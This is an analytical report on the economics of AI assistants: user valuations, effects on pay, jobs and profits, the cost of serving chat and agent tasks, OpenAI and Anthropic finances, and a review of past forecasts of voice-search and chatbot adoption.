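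The payment figures also look low beside the time savings. An employee on $30 an hour who saves 2.2 hours a week saves about $290 worth of work a month, yet the median user would give AI up for $11. Part of the difference is that many users in the payment survey don't use AI for work, but using it for work raised the median value by only about $9. Employees who save time on a task usually get another task rather than a shorter day, so most of the benefit may go to the employer. Employees may also overestimate how much time they save.

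The question covers all assistants together, so it doesn't measure what any one company's product is worth. A user might value access to all assistants at $100 a month but place little value on ChatGPT in particular if Gemini were a good substitute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued assistants.

### Pay, hours and jobs

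If employers benefit from the time saved, they might pass some of that benefit on to workers as higher pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for this effect in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, marketing, teaching and customer support. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of earnings and hours.

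Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours by December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employers encouraged use and 4% more if they didn't, but the records showed that they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) similarly reports that AI users in the United States are more likely to have had good jobs already. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after November 2022.

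The lack of a detectable rise in pay is less surprising than it sounds. An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average time saved at about 3%. If employers had passed on a third of that gain to workers, pay would have risen by 1%, too little for the study to detect. It is harder to explain why there was also no detectable rise in pay for heavy users who said they saved more than an hour a day, which is over 12% of an eight-hour day.

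Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of that time went into new work. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing policies on its use. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils who had used one.

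But chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. Switching jobs often brings a raise even without a chatbot, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that people new to a job may simply find chatbots more useful.

Effects on the number of jobs were also small. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. But about four-fifths of firms weren't using AI at the time, so most firms could hardly have reported a change.

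### Profits

In the latest annual survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). That had hardly changed from 39% in the 2025 report (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Yet 80% of those using AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive.

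The 37% is a share of the 1,719 people who answered, not of companies, as news reports often describe it. Respondents judged the effect themselves, and many firms would struggle to separate AI's contribution from other influences on profit. A yes-or-no measure can also stay flat while gains grow at firms that already have them. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since the share reporting a significant benefit worth at least 5% of profit also stayed at about 6%.

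*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### A lag or low value?

One explanation is that the benefits take time to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up in the following decade, after firms had reorganised around computers. On this view, companies are now paying for training and new procedures that will benefit them later. The Danish evidence offers some support, because about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into existing work, and that effort should decrease over time.

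The data on pay are also old, ending in December 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. By mid-2026, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. That is a direct saving, though the survey didn't measure its size.

The other explanation is that most of the tasks are not worth much. Writing an email slightly faster, for example, rarely brings in another customer. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Collis contrasts this with forecasts of 0.5 percentage points a year from the economist Tyler Cowen and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs.

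If workers turned all of the 2.2% of hours already saved into equally valuable output, and labour makes up about 60% of production costs, productivity would rise by about 1.3%, nearly twice what Acemoglu expects in a decade. Either his forecast is too low, workers overstate their savings, or much of the saved time goes into work of little value.

Employers' optimism is weak evidence that AI's effects lag its adoption. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

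Time saved per user has not grown, which also counts against the simplest version of the lag argument, in which people steadily get more out of AI as they learn. The evidence better fits a version in which a minority gains a great deal and others gradually copy them. That would explain why the averages are small while some workers save a full day each week and some users refuse $500. Linking the Danish surveys to pay records for 2025 and 2026 would help test this version, because any gains should appear first among the heaviest users and at the firms that have trained them.

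## What current assistants cost and earn

Whether a company can make money from a user who would give up AI for a month for $11 depends on what it costs to answer their questions and on who pays. OpenAI, most of whose users pay nothing, expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). That is about nine times what Amazon lost on its devices in an average year. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, came close to breaking even on its operations in the third quarter.

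### What each reply costs

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are usually a little shorter than a word. The provider's cost of supplying one user or one conversation, called the *cost to serve*, rises with the length of the conversation so far and of the new reply.

Reasoning models cost more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer produces eleven times as much text as the answer alone.

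An agent's task can cost far more than a single reply because it takes many steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the task, and the model processes the whole record at every step. Ten steps then require processing 55,000 tokens, and 100 steps require about 5 million, or 92 times as many. Providers can avoid much of this processing by storing earlier results, but long tasks remain expensive.

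Training costs the same however many people use the finished model. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per user with 100 million users, or $1 per user with a billion. The cost per reply doesn't fall in this way, because twice as many replies take roughly twice as much computing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden of paying for replies may still not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly. Training becomes a recurring expense if a company needs a new model every few months to keep its customers.

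### One free user for a month

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by Roodman and Bye for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the price of answering questions from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, could score 75% at $0.0004 a question.

A free user who sends 26 messages a week, the average for all ChatGPT users in mid-2025, would send about 113 a month. At Luna's price, those would cost 4.5 cents. A real message may cost more than an exam question because it can come with a long conversation and need a longer answer, so the table includes two higher prices. The table assumes that 95% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing.

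| Cost per message | Monthly cost per free user | Yearly cost for 1.14 billion free users |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0004 | 4.5 cents | $0.6 billion |
| $0.004 | 45 cents | $6.2 billion |
| $0.01 | $1.13 | $15 billion |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Its figure is a little below the 58 cents that Character.AI spent on computing per monthly user, and that company's users chatted for much longer. Free users probably send fewer messages than subscribers, which would make the true cost lower. The table also leaves out the 1.5 billion images that ChatGPT's users make each week. At an assumed 2 cents each, these would add $1.6 billion a year.

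Agent tasks would change the result more. At 0.4 cents a step, one 200-step task a month would cost 80 cents, more than all the ordinary messages of the user in the middle row.

### Why bills rise while ability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, the same exam score cost 30 cents a question. At that price, the free user's 113 messages a month would have cost $34. Prices fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a level of ability first appears, and about half as fast two years later.

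*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline, using 21,024 list prices for models that developers can use in their own products. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average price per token rose about 7% a year. Adjusted for ability, it fell about 40% a year, entirely because models became more capable. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, so the true price may well have fallen.

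The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while Zhu averaged prices across models of all abilities. Suppose a company pays $10 for a job done with this year's best model. Next year a small model can do the same job for 77 cents, but the company buys the new best model and pays $10.70. The price of the same quality of work has fallen thirteenfold, but the company's bill has risen by 7%.

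People also use more of what gets cheaper. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* connects this to the Jevons paradox, in which making a technology more efficient increases total spending on it. After a 40% price cut, spending rises only if use grows by more than 67%. After a thirteenfold cut, use would have to grow more than thirteenfold, but ChatGPT's messages grew only about sixfold in the year to June 2025. So if prices fell that fast, growth in messages alone can't explain rising bills. Better models, longer reasoning and agents probably account for much of the rest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's spending on coding agents was rising fast and that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

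### Subscriptions, businesses and advertising

Just over 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in early 2026. If that share was the same in the autumn, about 60 million people were paying. If each paid $20 a month, the 2023 launch price of OpenAI's Plus plan, they would bring in $14.4 billion a year. That is less than a third of the company's current annualised revenue of about $50 billion, though some subscribers pay more than $20 and others less.

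OpenAI also sells to companies and software developers, and it shows advertisements. It has not given dollar figures for each source, but its growth rates allow a rough check of the subscription estimate. OpenAI said its run rate from enterprise customers doubled in the third quarter. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that total revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. If other revenue did not shrink, enterprise customers supplied at most half of the total before this growth and at most two-thirds after it. At least a third, or about $17 billion a year, would then come from other sources, which roughly fits the subscription estimate plus some advertising.

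Anthropic depends mainly on businesses, which supplied roughly 80% of its revenue according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each paying at least $100,000 over 12 months, accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, or about $230 each, which is close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one of them could reduce Anthropic's revenue as much as losing millions of individuals.

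Anthropic's existing customers, as a group, also spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a *net revenue retention* of about 900%. Many of them could still have left. The figure would also be 900% if 90 of 100 customers left and the other ten each spent 90 times as much as before.

### The latest accounts

OpenAI's audited results for 2025 were leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures. Anthropic published its results for the third quarter of 2026 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

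| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Operating costs per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $1.35 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $0.92 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1.03 |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Computing bought at short notice costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

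Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that most of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes convertible into the company's shares had become more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. The operating result is therefore a better guide than the net loss to the cost of running assistants.

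OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter. Its current revenue rate is equivalent to $12.5 billion a quarter, which implies that it spends about $2.08 for each dollar of revenue. That ratio would be better than in 2025, but still about twice Anthropic's. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate of spending.

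### Why run rates are hard to compare

OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue (often one month's) scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites.

In September, news outlets had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $20 billion difference came from how sales through cloud companies are counted. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI records only its $80 share for some such sales. Both end up with $80, but Anthropic's revenue looks 25% higher. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to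 restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. That is far more than OpenAI's $50 billion figure but slightly less than its $70 billion figure, so the comparison depends on which one is used. It is also imprecise, because Anthropic was growing so fast that its September revenue was probably well above the quarter's monthly average.

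A run rate also assumes that recent revenue will continue. Anthropic's $68 billion run rate is nearly twice the roughly $35 billion it earned in the 12 months to September. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines subscription revenue with a projection of how much customers will use its products. That projection is less certain than a signed subscription because a company that pays by use can cut its spending the next day.

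### Would people stay if they had to pay the full cost?

Optimists argue that the losses are an investment in winning customers, and that serving those customers gets cheaper every year. Sceptics think investors are paying for much of the demand, which would shrink if users had to cover the full cost.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that prices may have fallen partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks separately at models that any company can download and run, and argues that price falls for these models more likely reflect technical progress. This makes sense because many companies can offer the same model, and few would want to sell it at a loss for long.

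Anthropic's accounts also support the optimists. Its costs fell from $1.35 to $1.03 per dollar of revenue in two quarters, even though price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Long contracts make each reply cheaper while demand is growing, but if demand falls short, the companies may still have to pay for computers they don't need.

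Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, found that the prices developers pay for Google's models were tripling each year and that OpenAI's flagship "was seemingly subsidized for a while" before its price rose again. OpenAI's revenue still grew by half between the second and third quarters, so higher prices did not drive away business customers as a group. Revenue has not grown since then, which is harder to interpret. Landymore reports that customers had not increased their spending, but insiders blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

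Free users would probably react more strongly. In Collis's survey, 44% gave up AI tools for $1, which suggests that even a small charge could lose a large part of the audience, although accepting money to stop is not the same as refusing to pay. ChatGPT's 5% subscription rate doesn't measure how many would stay without a free version, because people who would pay if they had to can currently use it for free.

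Advertising could make that question less important. Character.AI earned 21 cents per user per month from advertisements. At that rate, ChatGPT's free users would bring in about $2.9 billion a year, enough to cover the lowest cost in the earlier table but less than half of the middle one. ChatGPT might earn more because people ask it about things they want to buy. OpenAI says its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", but forecasters can't tell whether it covers the cost of serving free users without knowing the revenue per free user.

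Free chat also seems too cheap to explain most of OpenAI's losses. Even the table's highest estimate of its cost, $15 billion a year, is only a third of the $45 billion the company expects to burn. The rest must come from training, research, adding capacity and serving paying customers, whose agent tasks may cost more than their subscriptions bring in. Investors therefore seem to be subsidising the development of new models more than free chat.

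Experiments with usage limits could provide better evidence about free users. A company could lower the message limit for randomly chosen free users and count how many subscribed, how many stayed on the free version with fewer messages, and how many left. It would also need to ask those who left whether they had switched to another free assistant.

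## Published adoption forecasts and how they turned out

Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed to spend about $1.6 trillion, much of it on computing, because they expect many more people and companies to use AI assistants. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Several well-known ones greatly overestimated how much people would use voice assistants and bots by 2020, and a few years later sceptics greatly underestimated the use of ChatGPT. Many other forecasts were about quantities that nobody measures, so their accuracy can't be checked.

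*The AI Bookie*, a column in AI Magazine, records bets that can be judged clearly when they come due and discourages those that are "too general to be evaluated". In 2019 it covered a bet involving the researchers Chris Welty and Lora Aroyo on the future of voice interfaces to assistants. The abstract gives neither the terms nor a winner, so the bet can't be scored from it, but the column's rules are a good standard for other forecasts. A forecast needs a measurable quantity, a stated group of people or firms, and a date.

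### Half of all searches by speech or image

In September 2014 Andrew Ng, chief scientist at Baidu, China's largest search engine, told a meetup in San Francisco that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", according to VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech* (2014). One in ten of Baidu's queries already came by speech. Ng told Fast Company much the same that month, but on the condition that progress continued at its current rate, according to the passage quoted in Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019). Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave the same estimate at the company's annual conference, according to China Internet Watch's *Baidu World 2014* (2014). The forecast was therefore a company position, and Baidu had speech software to promote.

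The forecast's deadline was September 2019. Adviso noted that year that neither Baidu nor Google had recently published voice's share of searches, so the best evidence comes from surveys. SISTRIX, which makes software for search marketers, surveyed people in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in December 2017 and again in November 2019, and found no significant growth in their use of voice. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American mobile users, 23% used voice search or voice commands every day and 40% never did. If everyone searched equally often, the other 60% would have had to make five of every six of their searches by voice for voice to reach half of all searches.

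These surveys count people, not searches, and none covers China, so they can't strictly refute a forecast about Baidu. But they make it very unlikely that half of searches worldwide were by voice, and image searches would have had to make up an enormous gap for the two together to reach half.

In 2016 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that 20% of queries in its mobile app and on Android phones in the United States were spoken. This is Google's only figure from the period, and it is easy to misread because, as SISTRIX points out, Google counts commands such as "Call X" and "Set the alarm to 6 o'clock" as voice queries.

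### How comScore got the credit

The investor Mary Meeker included Ng's forecast in a widely read slide deck on internet trends in June 2016. A summary reposted by Marketerium (2016) still credits Ng and mentions images, but changes the date to 2020. The American Library Association's *Voice Control* later attributed the estimate to Meeker.

The forecast changed more that autumn, losing both its reference to image searches and its attribution to Ng. The marketing agency Edit reproduces a tweet of 3 November 2016, apparently from an industry event, that reads "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020" and credits comScore, a company that measures online audiences. Bizibl's *Just say it* repeated the claim as something "ComScore says", and even the polling company YouGov attributed it to a comScore report.

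SISTRIX looked for the number in comScore's study of voice technology and did not find it. In January 2020 the search consultant Brodie Clark asked comScore about it. The company replied that it had never published the prediction and pointed to Ng. When Clark asked what it had done to correct the error, comScore said it explained this whenever anyone asked.

People had come to cite a guess about Chinese searches by speech or image as a research company's finding about voice searches worldwide. This version was more useful to agencies that sold advice on preparing websites for voice search. It also seemed better supported, because readers could expect a measurement company to have based it on data.

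### The growth that Ng's forecast required

Adoption often follows an S-curve, and the simplest version is the *logistic* curve. Forecasters work with it by converting a share into *odds*, the share that has switched divided by the share that has not. At 10% the odds are 0.1/0.9, or one to nine, and at 50% they are one to one. On a logistic curve that ends at 100%, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year.

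The log-odds are −2.20 at 10% and 0 at 50%, so getting from one to the other in five years takes a rise of about 0.44 a year, which multiplies the odds by 1.55 each year. Baidu's share would have gone from 10% to 15%, 21%, 29%, 39% and finally 50%, with more than a quarter of the growth in the last year.

Adviso reports that Baidu's voice search was about two years old in 2014, so its share had grown by roughly five percentage points a year. Five more years at that pace would have brought it to 35%. Growth "at its current rate" would therefore reach 50% only if the rate means something like growth in the odds, or if image searches made up the difference.

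A rise of 0.44 a year in log-odds is fast but possible. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months of 2025 and 2026, a rate of 0.48 a year. The weaker assumption was that voice's share would keep climbing towards 100%. Ng attributed the growth to the many Chinese users who had first come online by phone and had never learned to search by typing, a large but limited group. Speaking also saves more time over typing in Chinese than in English. If only 20% of searches suited voice, Baidu's 10% in 2014 was already half the maximum, and voice alone could never have reached 50%.

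### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that makes this problem easy to see. Suppose *M* people will eventually adopt a product and *N* have done so already. Then

new adopters this year = (*p* + *q* × *N*/*M*) × (*M* − *N*).

The first bracket is the chance that a person who has yet to adopt does so this year, and the second is the number of such people. In the first bracket, *p* covers people who act on advertising or news without waiting for anyone else, and *q* × *N*/*M* covers people who copy others, so this term grows as adoption spreads. If *p* is zero, the model gives a logistic curve.

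Multiplying out the brackets gives

new adopters = *pM* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*M*)*N*².

While *N* is small, the last term is tiny. Forecasters can therefore estimate *pM* and *q* − *p* from early figures, but very different ceilings fit the same two values. For example, a product with a ceiling of 100 million people, *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.5 has the same *pM* and *q* − *p* as one with a ceiling of 500 million, *p* = 0.002 and *q* = 0.492. Both start with a million adopters in the first year.

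| End of year | Adopters, ceiling of 100 million | Adopters, ceiling of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 4 | 7.9 million | 8.0 million |
| 5 | 12.4 million | 12.8 million |
| 8 | 37.7 million | 45.3 million |
| 10 | 63.1 million | 95.7 million |
| 15 | 97.6 million | 362.6 million |

After five years the totals differ by less than 4%, which a survey or a sales estimate could easily miss. Ten years later, one product has nearly four times as many adopters as the other. The smaller product adds the most people in its tenth year, when half of its eventual adopters already have it. By the time its growth clearly slows, a forecast of how many people will eventually adopt it is much less useful.

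Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the ceiling from something other than the growth figures, such as the number of searches people make while driving or cooking. The model also counts only first-time adopters and assumes none leave, so it describes chatbot sign-ups better than weekly users. It can't predict a share of searches either, because that depends on how much each adopter uses the product.

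### Gartner's predictions for 2020

Gartner, the company behind the hype cycle, made one of the most quoted forecasts about automated service. It said that by 2020 customers would "manage 85% of their relationships with the enterprise without interacting with a human", as quoted in Digital Leadership Associates' *Do you think we will ever manage our B2B relationships without interacting*. Craig Bailey, a marketing consultant, traced the forecast to a brochure for a Gartner event in 2011. A May 2011 blog post, The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020*, described it as a prediction about corporate buyers and salespeople.

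The forecast came out three years before Alexa and did not mention bots. Later writers linked it to chatbots because chatbots had become fashionable. Whether it came true depends on what "manage" means. Someone who pays every bill in a bank's app and phones the bank once a year has handled most of the relationship without a person, but has still interacted with one. Gartner later made a more modest prediction that a survey could measure, that 25% of customer service operations would use virtual assistants by 2020 (I-Connect007, *25% of Customer Service Operations Will Use Virtual Customer Assistants by 2020*).

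In October 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that by 2020 "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen", and cited Amazon's Echo and Google Home as the cause. It described its predictions as "provocative" and did not say whether asking a speaker for the weather counted as a browsing session. According to SISTRIX, Gartner's source was a 2014 Google survey of how existing voice search users used the technology, which could not show how common voice search was.

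It also predicted that by 2020 the average person would talk to bots more often than to their spouse, according to TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*. An unmarried person would meet that threshold by asking Siri one question, because they have no spouse to talk to.

That December, Gartner (2016) forecast that 20% of people's interactions with their smartphones would go through assistants by 2019. It also reported that 54% of British and American respondents had used Siri in the previous three months. That figure included people who had tried Siri only once, while the forecast was about the share of phone use that would go through assistants. To reach 20%, a person who does 50 things a day on a phone would need to do ten of them through an assistant. Phone makers could have checked the forecast against their logs, but they did not publish any result.

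### What firms planned and what they did

The software company Oracle commissioned an October 2016 survey of 800 senior marketing and sales executives in Britain, France, the Netherlands and South Africa. In Oracle's report, *Can Virtual Experiences Replace Reality?*, 36% said they had already introduced chatbots and another 44% said they planned to by 2020. Articles about chatbots quoted the combined figure of 80% for years.

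By 2020, 2% of firms in the European Union with at least ten employees had a chat service in which software wrote replies to customers, according to CDE Almería's *Artificial intelligence in EU enterprises*. These firms are very different from those Oracle surveyed, which worked in online retail, telecommunications and high-tech manufacturing. Most small European firms have no service department to automate. The EU definition may also leave out bots that only gave customers buttons to click.

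Even so, Oracle's figure for bots already in use in 2016 was 18 times the EU's figure four years later. Some respondents probably overstated what they were using, since a third also said they had already introduced virtual reality and nearly a third said the same of robotics. The survey recorded intentions, which are easy to state, and Oracle sold the kind of software it was asking about. A fair test would have been to survey the same 800 people again in 2020. Onlim's *What Comes After The Chatbot Hype?* reports that fewer than 1% of 20,000 business-to-business websites used chatbots in 2019, which also suggests low adoption, though Onlim sells chatbots and doesn't explain how the sites were chosen.

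### $80 billion from contact centres

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Gartner (2022) predicted that conversational AI would cut contact-centre labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. It expected software to automate one in ten agent interactions by then, up from 1.6%.

An $80 billion saving is hard to reconcile with automating a tenth of contact-centre agents' work. Gartner estimated that there were 17 million agents worldwide, so software would replace the work of 1.7 million. To save $80 billion, those agents would have to cost an average of $47,000 a year each, which is high for a workforce with many people in lower-wage countries such as the Philippines. Gartner also expected savings from partial automation, such as having a bot collect the customer's name and policy number, which could shorten a call by up to a third. But partial automation would probably have had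 to save more than full automation for the total to reach $80 billion.

Although 2026 is almost over, no published total shows whether Gartner's forecast came true. Automating one in ten customer service interactions looks reachable, since T-Tech's new agent closed 81% of its chats without a person and Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of the company's chats, but companies with good results are the most likely to publish them. The forecast saving looks less certain. Only 20% of the service leaders Gartner surveyed in late 2025 had reduced their number of agents because of AI, though cutting hours or outside contracts would also save money.

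Gartner's newer forecasts point the other way. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolved, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expected data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to raise prices to make a profit, tasks to become more complicated, and specialists to be expensive. At the 0.4 cents a message that seemed realistic for ordinary chat, $3 would pay for 750 messages. The forecast therefore depends mostly on specialists, suppliers' profit margins and long agent tasks, and it assumes that these will outweigh the rapid fall in the price of a given level of ability. Companies record their cost per resolution, so it should be possible to check the forecast.

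### Predictions that ChatGPT would fade

After ChatGPT's release, the prominent forecasting errors were underestimates. In December 2022, Business Insider's *Viral chatbot ChatGPT will be overhyped, then overlooked, and then, perhaps, essential* applied the hype cycle to ChatGPT. The article correctly predicted that there would be a backlash and that workers would begin to use such tools routinely. But ChatGPT was never overlooked. It had more than 100 million weekly users in November 2023, even after its web traffic dipped in the middle of that year.

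The article also quoted other sceptics, not all of whom were forecasting adoption. Ian Bogost's complaint in The Atlantic that ChatGPT was "dumber than you think" was about quality, and people can use a flawed product heavily. The writer Ryan Broderick said he was "getting bored fast". Many early users may have felt the same, since the first cohort's messages declined in 2023.

Tae Kim of Barron's compared ChatGPT with Alexa and Siri, which had "never fulfilled their initial promise". Alexa and Siri were the *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from. They were a reasonable choice, but the comparison didn't imply that users would leave ChatGPT. Most Alexa users kept using it, even though they didn't move from setting timers to shopping. The comparison supported a forecast that people would keep using ChatGPT for a few simple things. That forecast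 would also have been too pessimistic, but less so than a forecast that users would leave.

Some people remained sceptical after the first year. Engadget's *Chatbots promise a future that will never arrive*, an anniversary essay from 2024, said chatbots "still haven't caught on in the ways we were told they would". It cited a leaked figure that up to a quarter of Alexa buyers stopped using the device in the second week, but didn't mention that at least three-quarters continued. Its central argument was that people don't trust chatbots enough to embrace them. ChatGPT's audience more than tripled between November 2023 and November 2024, so either people trusted it more than the essay assumed or they were willing to use it without much trust for tasks such as drafting emails they would read before sending.

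### OpenAI's target of a billion users

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Seven months later, in late July 2026, it was about to reach that number, according to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), which cites The Information. The article attributes the delay to competition from Gemini and Claude and a troubled launch for GPT-5, which failed to speed up growth.

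OpenAI's target was plausible given ChatGPT's recent growth. Weekly users had doubled from about 350 million to 700 million in the eight months to July 2025. The target lay between the 920 million users ChatGPT would have had by the end of the year if it had kept adding 44 million a month and the nearly 1.1 billion it would have had if it had kept doubling every eight months. The actual figure was somewhere between the 800 million of October and the 900 million of early 2026, so OpenAI missed by 10% to 20%. That error is small compared with those of the other forecasts, but OpenAI was forecasting only a short way ahead and had its own data.

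Forecasts based on S-curves can mistake a temporary slowdown for an approaching limit on users. The average monthly gain fell from 45 million users in the autumn of 2025 to 21 million over the next ten months. Growth on a Bass curve, a type of S-curve, peaks at about half the ceiling, so someone who fitted one in July 2026 might have put the ceiling near 1.6 billion and expected growth to keep slowing. But two months later OpenAI reported 1.2 billion users. Growth can also slow because a rival has a good year or a model disappoints.

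### The scores

Of the twelve claims below, only OpenAI's target had a number, a date and a later published figure that measured the same thing.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, 2014 | "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images" in five years | Probably far too high | Only with Baidu's data |
| False comScore version, 2016 | "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020" | Almost certainly far too high | Only with search companies' data |
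| Gartner, 2011 | Customers to manage 85% of relationships without a human by 2020 | Depends on the definition | No |
| Gartner, October 2016 | 30% of browsing sessions without a screen by 2020 | Almost certainly far too high | No, nobody counts such sessions |
| Gartner, 2016 | More conversations with bots than with a spouse by 2020 | Unknown | No |
| Gartner, December 2016 | 20% of smartphone interactions through assistants by 2019 | Probably too high | Only with phone makers' data |
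| Oracle's respondents, 2016 | 80% had chatbots or planned them by 2020 | 2% of EU firms had one | Roughly, since the firms differ |
| Gartner, 2022 | AI to "reduce agent labor costs by $80 billion" in 2026 | Uncertain | Not from published totals |
| Gartner, 2022 | "one in 10 agent interactions will be automated by 2026" | Plausible | Not from published totals |
| Business Insider, 2022 | ChatGPT to be "overhyped, then overlooked, and then, perhaps, essential" | Never overlooked | Roughly, since it gave no number |
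| Engadget, 2024 | Chatbots' promised future "will never arrive" | 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by 2026 | Not finally, since it has no deadline |
| OpenAI, for the end of 2025 | One billion weekly users | About seven months late | Yes |

These forecasts are a biased sample. Writers repeat startling predictions and forget dull ones, so a list of famous forecasts makes forecasters look worse than they are. The best way to avoid this bias is to collect predictions before anyone knows the outcomes and then score all of them.

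### Expert panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults.

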